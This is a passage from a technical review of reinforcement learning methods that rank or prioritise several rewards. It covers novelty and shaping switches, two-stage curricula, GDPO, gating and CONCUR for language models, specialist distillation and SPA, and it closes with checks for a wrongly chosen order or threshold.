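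$$N_j(\tau)=-\sum_t\log\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If $N_j(\tau)$ is at least the novelty threshold δ for every earlier policy $\pi_j$, the agent learns from the task reward on that trajectory. Otherwise, it ignores the task reward and, at each step, gets a diversity reward of $-\lambda\log\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)$ for each earlier policy that the trajectory resembles too closely.

Suppose there is one earlier policy and the threshold is 5. If the earlier policy would have taken each of a trajectory's ten actions with probability 0.9, the trajectory's novelty is 1.05. The agent therefore gets only the diversity reward, which pushes it towards other actions. If the earlier policy would have taken five of the ten actions with probability 0.1 each, the novelty is 12.0 and the task reward counts.

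Zhou and colleagues' switch uses all the trajectories without mixing the two rewards on any of them. They considered adding a weighted diversity reward to every trajectory, but this could pull the agent away from strategies that are good at the task. The designer would also have to reduce the weights gradually during training, which gets harder with every new policy. Discarding the familiar trajectories would waste most of the data early in training.

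The threshold is hard to set because novelty adds up over the steps of a run and increases with the randomness of the earlier policies. A run of 50 actions, each of which the earlier policy would have taken with probability 0.9, has a novelty of 5.3 and counts as new. If the earlier policy chose among four actions with equal probability, every run of ten actions would have a novelty of 13.9. The designer therefore has to adapt the threshold to both run length and randomness. A threshold that is too low lets the agent find the same strategy again, while one that is too high can force it away from good strategies.

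Zhou and colleagues prove that their switching objective solves the original problem with a stricter diversity requirement. This result can hold only if the diversity reward is small enough compared with the task reward. With δ = 5 and λ = 1, a trajectory with a novelty of 4.9 would earn a diversity reward of 4.9. If winning earns only 1, the agent would get more reward by staying just below the threshold than by crossing it and winning.

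On a hard map in the strategy game StarCraft II, RSPO found six visually distinct winning strategies in six rounds of training. Zhou and colleagues also describe it as the first method to learn the best policy in a set of stag-hunt games, where agents gain most by cooperating, without game-specific knowledge. RSPO ranks novelty above the task, so a trajectory that wins in a familiar way earns no task reward. This suits a designer who wants a collection of strategies, but not a warehouse owner who wants one good robot.

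### Switching by state

The designer may not know where extra rewards would help. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, let a second learning agent decide. In their method, ROSA, the Controller learns the task, while the Shaper decides from the current state whether to switch on an extra reward and how large to make it. The Shaper loses one point for switching on a reward, so it should do this only where the reward helps the Controller enough to outweigh the loss. The Shaper also earns a bonus when the Controller reaches rarely visited states.

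While the switch is on, the Controller's extra reward at time $t$ is

$$F_t=b_t-\frac{b_{t-1}}{\gamma},$$

where $b_t$ is the number chosen by the Shaper. Each payment is taken back one step later with interest. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the Shaper chooses 0.9 and then 0, the Controller receives 0.9 and then loses 1. Discounting reduces the later loss to 0.9, so the two cancel. The extra rewards therefore don't change which policy is best, and Mguni and colleagues prove this for the full method. They also report better results than earlier shaping methods on tasks with sparse rewards.

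Because the extra rewards cancel out, it is less obvious why they help. They have nearly the same form as *potential-based shaping*, an older method that rewards the agent for moving to states with a higher score. Gupta and colleagues prove that such shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make estimates of it noisier. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. ROSA's advantage may come from choosing the extra rewards during learning, or from using algorithms that estimate values before a run ends and so respond to an extra reward before the loss that cancels it.

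With ROSA, the designer does not have to write an auxiliary reward but must still check the scale of the task reward. ROSA applies a fixed penalty of 1 each time it switches the auxiliary reward on. If the whole task yields a reward of only 0.1, the benefit of switching will rarely exceed the penalty unless the bonus for rare states makes up the difference. The designer must also choose this bonus and how long the auxiliary reward tends to stay on.

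### Switching by stage

Some tasks are hard to learn because an agent can score well by doing very little. A robot penalized for energy use may learn to avoid the penalty by standing still, and never learn to reach its goal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits training into two stages. The agent first learns from a base reward $r_b$ for the task, then from the full reward $r_b+w_c r_c$, where $r_c$ covers constraints such as smooth driving or low energy use, and $w_c$ is their weight. The algorithm stores both rewards for every step, so it can reuse the data from the first stage in the second.

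The switch happens once the *actor*, the part of the agent that chooses actions, has done well enough by the critic's estimate for a set number of steps. In the version based on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, this means that the estimated action value has stayed above a set level. To choose that level, the designer needs a rough idea of how much base reward is attainable. Doubling the base reward without adjusting the level would make the switch come too early. Freitag and colleagues found that agents learned faster with their automatic switch than with a switch after a fixed number of steps.

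The experiments used standard control tasks with a penalty for large actions, and a mobile robot that had to reach a goal while keeping to a planned path and a reference speed. Compared with training on the full reward from the start, two-stage training helped most when the constraint terms had a high weight. On a task where the agent has to spin an object with a finger, ordinary training got stuck satisfying only the constraint. Two-stage training kept or improved the base reward in almost every environment. It made less difference when the task was easy or too hard to learn.

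The benefit of the first stage carries over mainly through the trained network. When Freitag and colleagues reset the network at the switch, most of the benefit disappeared, but deleting the stored data hardly mattered.

The second stage of a two-stage curriculum maximises an ordinary weighted sum, so the designer still has to choose $w_c$, and introducing the rewards in order doesn't rank them. Suppose the warehouse robot first learns policy C by training on deliveries, and the designer then adds safety with a weight of 150. C still has the highest score because the weight is below the tipping point of 178, so slowing down would not raise the robot's score. The agent may also collide often in the first stage, since it learns nothing about safety until the second.

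### What each trigger requires the designer to know

| Method | What triggers the switch | What the designer supplies | Priority in the intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | A cost above its limit | Limits and a tolerance | Limits before reward |
| PCRPO | A cost entering or leaving a band | Limits and a band | Limits before reward |
| EIPO | A stage that stops making progress | A bonus and settings for α | Task before bonus |
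| HEPO | No switch; α changes gradually | An auxiliary reward and settings for α | Task return at least as good as with the auxiliary reward alone |
| RSPO | A trajectory too similar to earlier policies | A novelty threshold and λ | Novelty before task |
| ROSA | The Shaper's choice in each state | A bonus for rare states and a reward on a suitable scale | Task only |
| Two-stage curriculum | A good enough estimate from the critic | A level for the switch and a weight $w_c$ | None; weighted sum |

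A safety officer can set a limit such as a safety threshold and later check whether the robot complies. But nobody in the warehouse would know whether a novelty threshold should be 5 or 12, or what estimated action value shows that a robot is ready for the next stage. These numbers concern the learning algorithm, so the designer has to find them by experiment.

With a reference policy, the designer doesn't have to choose a number but must train a second policy. The guarantee is also weaker than with a limit. If the reference policy makes four deliveries an hour, the constraint requires at least four, even if the owner needs seven. An owner with a firm minimum should therefore state it as a limit and use the reference policy only to control the auxiliary reward.

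## Ranking rewards when training language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually compare several answers to the same question, or *prompt*. The model is the policy, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The rewards arrive once the answer is complete. A mathematics answer might earn one reward for being correct and another for being short, and most designers would rank correctness first. The calculation that turns these rewards into advantages must then preserve that ranking.

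### Scoring a group of answers

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) estimates advantages without a critic. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, often eight, and the algorithm adds up the rewards of each answer. It then standardises the totals to get the advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the rewards before normalizing them loses information. Suppose the model writes two answers, each of which can earn two rewards worth 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer now earns both rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover GDPO, calls this *reward collapse*.

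GDPO standardises each reward separately and adds the results. If $z_{ik}$ is the standardised score of answer $i$ on reward $k$, the sum is

$$u_i=\sum_k w_k z_{ik}.$$

In the example, an answer that earns both rewards now gets 1.41, compared with 0.71 for one that earns a single reward. A final step rescales the sums across all the prompts in the batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. In tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, GDPO did better than GRPO, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

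Standardising each reward separately also means that units don't matter, since multiplying the length reward by 100 leaves its standardised scores unchanged. But the weights then apply to differences measured in standard deviations within a group, which change from prompt to prompt, so a fixed weight doesn't set a fixed trade-off between the original rewards. If eight answers have almost the same length, a tiny difference in length can count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

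### Making one reward depend on another

A larger weight on correctness may not be enough to give it priority over brevity, because writing less is easier than solving harder problems. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights.

They recommend a *gate*, which lets an auxiliary reward count only when the primary reward reaches a set level $t$:

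$$r_{\text{aux}}\ \text{becomes}\ \begin{cases} r_{\text{aux}} & \text{if } r_{\text{primary}}\ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a gate, a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. In one set of experiments, models trained with a gate did better on the prioritised objective than models trained with only a larger weight on that objective.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) compared weighting rewards with gating them. They trained a model on correctness, reasoning quality and brevity, starting from an accuracy of 71.1% on competition problems. GDPO with equal weights and no gate cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, but accuracy fell to 55.9%. With a weight of 25 on correctness, accuracy recovered to 70.0%. With equal weights and a gate that gave wrong answers no reward for reasoning quality or brevity, accuracy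 rose to 73.4%.

### Why the gate is not enough

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gate doesn't force the model always to maximise the prioritised reward first, contrary to what Liu and colleagues claim. In the design it studies, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an answer passes if its primary reward is at least 0.5. The gate restricts only failing answers, which can't earn more from the auxiliary reward than from the primary one. Passing answers keep their full auxiliary reward.

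Consider a group of eight mathematics answers that are all correct. Seven have the same length reward and one has a reward lower by δ. The primary reward is the same for all eight, so its standardised scores are zero. The mean length reward is δ/8 below that of the seven, which puts the eighth answer 7δ/8 below the mean. The standard deviation is δ/√8, so the eighth answer gets

$$\frac{-7\delta/8}{\delta/\sqrt8}=-\frac{7}{\sqrt8}\approx-2.47.$$

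The δ cancels, so a difference of 0.01 has the same effect as a difference of 0.5.

Now suppose that in a second group of eight answers, four are correct and get the full reward for length, and four are wrong. Because of the gate, the wrong answers get 0 on both rewards. Each reward gives them a standardised score of −0.94, for a total of about −1.87. With both weights at 1, a correct answer in the first group that is very slightly too long scores lower than a wrong answer in the second.

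The half-correct group still has the larger overall effect on training, because all eight of its answers have large scores. Its squared scores sum to 28, compared with 7 for the all-correct group. But in the all-correct group, length alone determines which answers training makes more likely. When Leng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GDPO, about 16% of the mathematics groups were entirely correct by the end.

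A gate also doesn't preserve the primary reward's ranking of passing answers when that reward has more than two values. An essay that meets 80% of the judge's criteria and one that meets 60% both pass, so a higher auxiliary reward can rank the weaker essay above the stronger one.

### Moving the auxiliary scores into line

CONCUR leaves the weights and the primary scores alone but changes the standardised scores of each gated auxiliary. Its *order constraint* requires that an answer with a higher primary reward never gets a lower auxiliary score. Its *ceiling constraint* requires that all answers with the maximum primary reward get the same auxiliary score. The algorithm finds the scores that meet these constraints with the smallest sum of squared changes. This is a projection, like the ones for gradients, but it needs no gradients:

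1. Replace the auxiliary scores of all answers at the maximum primary reward with their average.
2. Sort the answers by primary reward. Wherever a score is higher than the next one up, replace both with their average, and keep merging neighbours until no scores are out of order.

In an invented example, four answers all pass the gate:

| Answer | Primary reward | Length reward | Standardised length score | With the order constraint | With both constraints |
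|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.22 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

The standardised primary scores are −1.31, −0.26, 0.78 and 0.78. GDPO gives answer 1 a total of −1.31 and answer 2 a total of −1.49, although answer 2 is better on the primary reward. After the projection, the totals are −1.92 and −0.87. Leng and colleagues prove that the totals always preserve the primary reward's ordering within a group if the primary reward gates every other reward and all weights are positive.

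Unlike an ordinary lexicographic order, the ceiling constraint does not let the auxiliary reward break ties between answers with the top score. In the all-correct mathematics group, every total becomes zero, while the wrong answers in the half-correct group stay at −1.87. The length reward can still widen the gap between correct and wrong answers by a factor of up to two, but it never favours the shorter of two correct answers.

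Even when all the answers sampled for a problem tie on correctness, training on them can change the model's accuracy. A model that gets a problem wrong one time in ten will still produce eight correct answers out of eight about 43% of the time. If its shorter answers to that problem are wrong more often, rewarding only brevity within such a group will reduce its accuracy.

### Results on three models

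Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT on an equal mix of four tasks. The primary rewards were correctness for mathematics, the share of tests passed for programming, and the weighted share of criteria met for instruction following and writing. Each task also had a gated length reward. Writing had a second gated auxiliary reward, the score from a *reward model* (a separate network trained to rate answers).

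For each prompt, the designers used the average length of the starting model's successful answers as the reference, so they didn't have to choose a length in tokens. An answer no longer than the reference earns 1, one 1.5 times as long earns 0.75, and one twice as long earns 0.

The evaluation used 15 benchmarks, six for mathematics and three for each of the other tasks. CONCUR-T applies both constraints throughout training, CONCUR-O applies only the order constraint, and CONCUR-A uses the data to determine when to lift the ceiling constraint.

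| Method | Mathematics, Qwen 4B | Writing, Qwen 4B | All 15, Qwen 4B | All 15, Qwen 8B | All 15, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 41.3 | 62.3 | 54.3 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| GDPO without the gated auxiliaries | 49.2 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| CONCUR-O | 42.2 | 66.8 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| CONCUR-T | 48.8 | 68.6 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.1 |
| CONCUR-A | 49.5 | 66.8 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 59.4 |

CONCUR-T and CONCUR-A averaged more than four points above GDPO on every model and beat the six other methods that Leng and colleagues tested. Dropping the gated auxiliaries raised mathematics scores by more than seven points on every model but lowered writing scores by more than four. Both versions of CONCUR kept most of the gain in mathematics and still scored higher than GDPO on writing.

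As expected, the order constraint alone raised the writing score by at least 4.5 points on every model, and adding the ceiling constraint raised the mathematics score by at least 6.6 points.

Reducing the weights was much less effective. Halving the weight of every gated auxiliary reward changed GDPO's average by less than two points on each model. When every response in a group is correct, a smaller weight shrinks the length scores but still ranks the responses by length.

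The results have several weaknesses. On the OLMo model, dropping the auxiliaries gave better results than CONCUR in both mathematics and programming. The model that judged the writing benchmarks had also supplied the writing reward during training. With a different judge, both versions still beat GDPO on writing, but on OLMo they scored below five of the seven rival methods. The comparison seems to use only one training run per method and model, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

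CONCUR also failed to meet some of the designer's lower-priority goals. On Qwen 4B, the average length reward of correct mathematics answers fell during training with CONCUR but rose with GDPO. A designer who needs solutions to be concise as well as correct would need another way to encourage concision.

Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the order constraint is wrong if the designer would let an auxiliary reward outweigh a small difference in the primary one. If a judge gives two essays 0.81 and 0.80, CONCUR never gives the second essay the higher auxiliary score, even if the reward model rates it much better. HERON would use its margins to treat such essays as tied, but CONCUR has no margin. CONCUR therefore suits a designer who wants a strict order and trusts even very small differences in the primary reward.

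### What CONCUR-A learns from data

The ceiling constraint discards useful information if the auxiliary reward measures something that the primary reward also measures. For example, if short programs usually pass more tests than long ones, the shorter of two programs that pass every test may be the better one.

CONCUR-A checks this on answers that pass the gate but have different primary rewards. It calculates the *agreement*, which is the share of pairs that the auxiliary puts in the same order as the primary minus the share it puts in the opposite order. The algorithm averages the agreement over all groups so far. It lifts the ceiling constraint for that auxiliary once it has at least 61 groups and the average is more than two standard errors above zero.

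| Auxiliary reward | Agreement, Qwen 4B | Agreement, Qwen 8B | Agreement, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, programming | 0.012 | 0.011 | −0.011 |
| Length, instruction following | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Length, writing | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.069 |
| Reward model, writing | 0.061 | 0.051 | 0.093 |

Most of these values are tiny. If no two programs have the same length reward, an agreement of 0.012 means that the length reward and the test results rank programs in the same order in 50.6% of pairs and in the opposite order in 49.4%. The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, so the rule eventually tests little more than whether the agreement is positive. On Qwen 8B, CONCUR-A lifted the constraint for programming at almost every step and scored 2.4 points lower on programming than CONCUR-T. Leng and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer CONCUR-T by default.

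In mathematics, all passing answers have the same primary reward, so they give the rule no information and the constraint always stays on. In writing, the decision hardly matters because only about 2% of passing answers reach the maximum. The rule also assumes that an auxiliary reward that agrees with the primary reward below the maximum remains a good guide at the maximum. Leng and colleagues say their experiments do not test this assumption.

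### Letting the auxiliary order only the correct answers

*PAPO* (2026) combines a primary reward that only checks the final result with an auxiliary *process reward*, which scores the reasoning in an answer against a written list of criteria. It standardises the process reward using only the correct answers and gives wrong answers a process score of zero.

PAPO is closer to a lexicographic order than CONCUR is, since its process reward decides between answers that tie on correctness. Leng and colleagues show that, when the primary reward only marks answers right or wrong, PAPO keeps exactly the part of the auxiliary score that their ceiling constraint removes.

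PAPO makes the mismatch larger in the length example. The slightly long answer in the all-correct group still gets −2.47. In the half-correct group, the correct answers all have the same length reward, so length contributes nothing and each wrong answer gets only −0.94.

Test results for PAPO are mixed. It won 28 of 30 comparisons in its own paper, across five model configurations and six benchmarks. In tests by Leng and colleagues, it had the lowest mathematics score of the seven rival methods on every model.

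The type of auxiliary reward probably explains much of the difference. A process reward favours correct answers with sound reasoning, which should help the model solve other problems, whereas a length reward favours correct answers that leave steps out. *PAPO* doesn't claim to work for every kind of auxiliary reward, and lists learned reward models among those still to be tested. A designer should ask whether learning to write more of the preferred correct answers would also make the model more accurate. If so, ordering the correct answers makes sense; otherwise, CONCUR's ceiling constraint is safer.

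### A specialist for each objective

Jang and colleagues train a set of specialist models instead of adding rewards together. One specialist might be trained for correct reasoning and another for conciseness. A student model, which begins from the same starting model as the specialists, then learns from them by *on-policy distillation*. The student generates an answer, a specialist computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

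The ranking decides which specialist corrects each answer:

1. The algorithm goes through the objectives in order. For a reward with a known maximum, an answer fails if it scores below that maximum. For a continuous reward, it fails if it scores below the group's average.
2. The specialist for the first failed objective becomes the teacher for that answer. A wrong answer that is also too long therefore goes to the specialist for correctness.
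3. If the answer passes every check, the student is its own teacher, so this step leaves it essentially unchanged.

The conciseness specialist might still favor tokens that the correctness specialist would make less likely. At each token, the algorithm therefore expresses every specialist's advice as changes to the student's log-probabilities. It then removes the part of the teacher's advice that conflicts with a higher-ranked specialist's. Jang and colleagues call this a heuristic because advice that agrees at each token can still lower a higher-ranked reward.

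They tested the method on a Cohere model with about 30 billion parameters, using problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. The main measure is the *retained gain*, which is 0% at the starting model's score and 100% at the score of the best specialist. With four specialists and five ranked objectives, the results were:

| Objective, in order | Full method | Without projection | Random specialist | Correctness-gated reward |
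|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91% | 54% | −54% | 57% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 70% | −2% | 56% |
| Verification | −7% | −18% | −40% | 3% |
| Efficiency | −2% | 4% | 54% | 31% |
| Conciseness | 28% | 40% | 76% | 25% |

The full method did best on the two highest-ranked objectives, as the ranking requires, and gained nothing on the next two. Choosing the specialist at random did the reverse, which is good evidence that the routing rule matters.

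The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The best specialist was only about four percentage points more accurate than the starting model, so retained gains of 91% and 57% correspond to accuracies of 74.8% and 73.4%. The benefit of projection is also uncertain, because the retained gains with and without it have standard errors of 15 and 13 percentage points, and Jang and colleagues trained each four-specialist version only once.

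A simpler test used one specialist for both correctness and reasoning quality and another for conciseness. The student retained 103% of the gain in both accuracy and reasoning quality, and 47% of the gain in conciseness. But the conciseness specialist seems to have taught the student very little, since the routing rule sent it only the 0.6% of answers that required a check against a higher-ranked specialist. The first specialist alone had 39% of the gain in conciseness, so the student may have learned most of its brevity from that one.

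Jang and colleagues warn of this effect, which they call *starvation*. If half of all answers pass each check, independently of the others, the specialist for the fifth objective teaches only one answer in 32. If almost no answer can pass a check, everything ranked below it drops out of training, just as it does when a threshold is set above the attainable level. The designer therefore needs to know both the order of the checks and roughly how many answers will pass each one. Each specialist also requires its own training run.

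### Harmlessness before helpfulness

Huang and colleagues built their ranking into pairs of answers, without using any human labels. In their method, Self-Priority Alignment (SPA), the model being trained also acts as the judge:

1. The model writes three or five answers to a prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness.
2. It then writes a refined answer, using the earlier answers and their scores, and scores that too.
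3. The algorithm keeps a prompt only if the refined answer beats all the others on both scores. It also discards prompts on which the scores vary too much or not at all.
4. It forms pairs in which the preferred answer is more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful.
5. Training makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

Huang and colleagues justify the ranking with the large-weight argument. A weighted sum with a large enough weight λ on harmlessness preserves the order, as long as the scores are bounded and differences in harmlessness can't be arbitrarily small. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, any weight above 20 is enough.

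The proof analyses a squared loss that includes λ, but SPA trains with a different loss that doesn't. The training loss weights each pair in proportion to a power of the difference between the two answers' total scores. Suppose one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness, and another scores 8 and 3. The first ranks higher, but both totals are 11, so the pair has a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from it. Pairs that contain the refined answer don't test the ranking either, because that answer is better on both scores.

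On 500 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, SPA nevertheless raised the harmlessness of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14, as scored by GPT-4o. A rival method, Self-Criticism, scored higher on helpfulness (7.68) but lower on harmlessness (9.65). SPA did not consistently lower scores on two tests of general ability.

The ranking may not have produced these gains. Huang and colleagues also chose pairs by a weighted sum of the same two scores, with harmlessness counting nine times as much as helpfulness. The resulting model was equally harmless, at 9.90, but less helpful, at 6.17. Yet when scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, this weighting orders answers almost exactly as the strict ranking does. The only exception is that two answers tie if one is a single point more harmless but scores 1 for helpfulness while the other scores 10. The extra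 helpfulness therefore probably comes from the refined answers and the filtering, which the weighted version lacked.

A strict ranking can favor a model that few designers would want. On the WildGuard dataset, GPT-4o gave SPA 8.85 for harmlessness and 6.22 for helpfulness, and gave a version that only imitated the preferred answers 9.79 and 3.20. The second model is better under the stated order, which puts harmlessness first. However, the scores may be unreliable, because a different judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated SPA as more harmless.

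### What the designer must supply

None of these methods learns the order of the objectives. CONCUR-A comes closest, but it only determines whether an auxiliary reward can be used to rank answers that have the maximum primary reward. The designer must still choose which reward is primary, which auxiliaries it gates, and what weight each one has.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the method works out |
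|---|---|---|
| GDPO with a gate | Primary reward, gate level, weights | The scale of each reward within a group |
| CONCUR-T | The same, with a strict order in mind | The smallest change to the auxiliary scores |
| CONCUR-A | The same as for CONCUR-T | Whether to lift the ceiling constraint |
| PAPO | An auxiliary that is a good guide among correct answers | Its scale among correct answers |
| Specialist distillation | The full order, a check for each objective, the specialists | Which specialist corrects each answer |
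| SPA | The order, definitions of harmlessness and helpfulness, filter settings | Scores and preference pairs |

A strict order also needs an accurate top-ranked score. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a judge has to score writing quality and harmlessness. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements of harmlessness with those of human assessors and found agreement on 82% to 94% of pairs. SPA gets its training scores from the much smaller model being trained, whose judgements are probably less accurate. If that model wrongly rates one of two equally safe answers a point more harmless, the ranking places it first even if the other is far more helpful.

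## Checking a trained agent for a wrong order or threshold

Training can finish normally even if the designer has chosen the wrong order or threshold. The agent behaves consistently, and the only sign of the mistake may be that a robot is slower or less safe than its owner expected. A reviewer can look for the cause with the four checks below, in the order given, because earlier results help to interpret later ones. Learning and random exploration should be off during every check, so that the results describe the policy people will use.

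### Train on each objective alone

The reviewer starts by training separate agents on each objective, with the other rewards switched off. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches safety levels of 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 in five runs on safety alone. The attainable level is then at least 0.99. A threshold of 0.995 is probably unattainable, while 0.985 is attainable, although two of the five runs missed it. With only the first run, the reviewer would have wrongly concluded that even 0.97 was impossible.

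The reviewer should also look at the behaviour that produced each number. If the robot is allowed to stay parked, a robot trained on safety alone will probably learn to do so and score 1.00. A robot can then meet a threshold of 0.995, but only by delivering nothing.

Training the robot on deliveries alone can show that a safety threshold is too low. This training produces policy C, which has a safety of 0.90. A threshold of 0.90 or less therefore has no effect, because the robot meets it without any safety training.

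The same runs help test whether the training method enforced the ranking. Under a strict order, the agent should do about as well on the top objective as an agent trained on that objective alone. If the robot reaches 0.99 on safety when trained on safety alone but only 0.95 under the ranking, either the lower-ranked rewards have made it less safe or training has stalled.

When Leng and colleagues trained a language model without the gated auxiliary rewards, its mathematics score rose, so the gate had not kept those rewards from reducing correctness. But its writing score fell, so an auxiliary reward can evidently help a model learn the primary task. When it does, the score from training on the primary reward alone is lower than the attainable score.

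### Count the decisions that a lower objective changes

A lower-ranked objective can have almost no effect on behaviour. To measure its effect, the reviewer takes a log of states and compares the action the agent chose in each state with the action it would have chosen without the lower reward. A fixed tie-breaking rule prevents random differences between the two.

In an invented log of 10,000 decisions, removing the delivery reward changes 40 actions, or 0.4%. The second reward hardly matters, and the robot behaves almost as if safety were its only objective. A second count helps to explain why:

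| Count out of 10,000 decisions | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one action passes the safety filter | 55 | 8,000 |
| The delivery reward changes the action | 40 | 40 |

Robot 1 almost never has a choice, so its slack is probably too small or its threshold out of reach. Robot 2 has plenty of choice, so more slack is unlikely to help. Its delivery values may need more training, or the warehouse may offer few faster routes among the safe ones.

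A few changed decisions can occasionally have a large effect. If a shift has 250 decisions, 40 changes in 10,000 average one per shift, and that one decision could be between a short aisle and a long one. The reviewer can check this by running whole shifts with and without the delivery reward and comparing deliveries per hour.

For policy-gradient methods, which have no filter, the reviewer can record how much of the lower objective's gradient remains after projection. If almost nothing remains in most updates, the agent is not learning the lower objective.

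For language models, Leng and colleagues measure an auxiliary reward's influence by the sum of its squared standardised scores, and divide that influence into three parts. In the earlier example with four answers, the length scores were 0, −1.22, 1.22 and 0, so the sum was 3. The order constraint reduces it to 2.25, and adding the ceiling constraint reduces it to 1.5. A quarter of the length reward's influence went against the primary reward's order, a quarter only ranked answers that already had the top primary score, and half was compatible with the priority.

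During GDPO training on Qwen 4B, the part that went against the primary order stayed small for programming and instruction following but grew to more than half for both writing auxiliaries. The reviewer should therefore measure it throughout training. Early figures can be too reassuring. Over the first 20 steps, the length reward's scores had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the primary scores in mathematics, programming and instruction following. The correlation was highest in mathematics, but dropping the auxiliaries there still gave a large improvement.

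### Change one threshold or one rank at a time

The third check is to retrain with slightly different settings. For five objectives with four thresholds, the reviewer can raise and lower each threshold once and swap each of the four neighbouring pairs in the order, making one change at a time. Including the original, this makes 13 settings, or 65 training runs with five random seeds each. Testing all 120 orders with five values per threshold would take 75,000 settings. The shorter test can miss interactions, such as a higher safety threshold that makes the delivery threshold unattainable.

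If raising the safety threshold increases safety and reduces deliveries, the threshold is affecting the agent's behavior, and the owner can choose among the resulting trade-offs. If nothing changes, the thresholds tried may all lie between the safety levels of two available policies, or they may be higher than any policy can reach. The runs on safety alone help distinguish these cases by indicating how much safety is attainable.

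If swapping two objectives changes nothing, their order doesn't matter in this environment. If the swap changes the results a lot, the owner can compare the two outcomes and choose one, as in the reversed-order test in *LPPG-RL*. A swap can also reveal a training failure. Under a strict order, moving an objective up cannot reduce the best value the ranking allows for it. So if deliveries clearly fall when the reviewer ranks them above avoiding damage to goods, at least one of the two runs has failed to find the best policy.

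The reviewer should plot each objective separately, because a weighted total can rise while one objective gets worse. Suppose a new setting lowers the robot's safety from 0.97 to 0.93 and raises its deliveries from 7 to 14 an hour. With a weight of 100 on safety, the total rises from 104 to 107, even though collisions rise from 30 to 70 per 1,000 shifts.

### Compare with a weighted sum that had the same tuning

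The last check is whether the ranking does better than a weighted sum. If the designer tried 12 thresholds, the weighted sum should be tested with 12 weights, using the same number of seeds and training steps. The owner can then choose from the separate plots without knowing which method produced which policy.

Experiments on low-impact agents show why equal tuning matters. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) wanted agents to complete a task without needlessly disturbing their surroundings. They based a side-effect reward on changes in the environment. For example, an agent loses a point when it opens a door and regains it when it closes the door, so only doors left open count in the end. A separate performance score, which the agents never received, measured the behaviour the designers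 wanted.

They used four small grid worlds:

- **Breakable bottles:** the agent delivers two bottles, but may drop one if it carries both at once. A dropped bottle breaks.
- **Unbreakable bottles:** the task is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- **Sokoban:** the agent must move a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, which is irreversible, or take more steps and push it somewhere it can be moved again.
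- **Doors:** the agent can reach the goal in six moves by leaving doors open, in eight by closing them behind it, or in ten by going around. The designers wanted the eight-move route.

Vamplew and colleagues compared several rules based on lexicographic order with an agent that learned from the task reward alone. One rule ranked the side-effect reward first, up to a threshold, and then maximised the task reward. Another rule applied thresholds to both rewards before maximising either one further. Agents with thresholds could learn to balance the task with its side effects, but during learning they sometimes stopped doing anything useful because every way of finishing the task seemed too likely to break the threshold.

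*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) compares the best of these rules, which sets a threshold on side effects only, with a weighted sum. The comparison covers nine settings: the original rewards, and versions with one reward at a time multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. The scores below are averages over 5,000 learning episodes and 100 repetitions.

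| Task | Ranking, original rewards | Weighted sum, original rewards | Ranking, best of nine | Weighted sum, best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.81 | 1.48 | 1.96 | 6.05 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.09 | 28.76 | 28.79 | 28.77 |
| Doors | 3.87 | −0.47 | 4.09 | 5.75 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.88 | 10.86 |

With the best setting for each method, the weighted sum does better than the ranking on two tasks and about equally well on the other two. The ranking looks far better on Sokoban with the original rewards, but its threshold had already been tuned for those rewards, while the weighted sum used equal weights.

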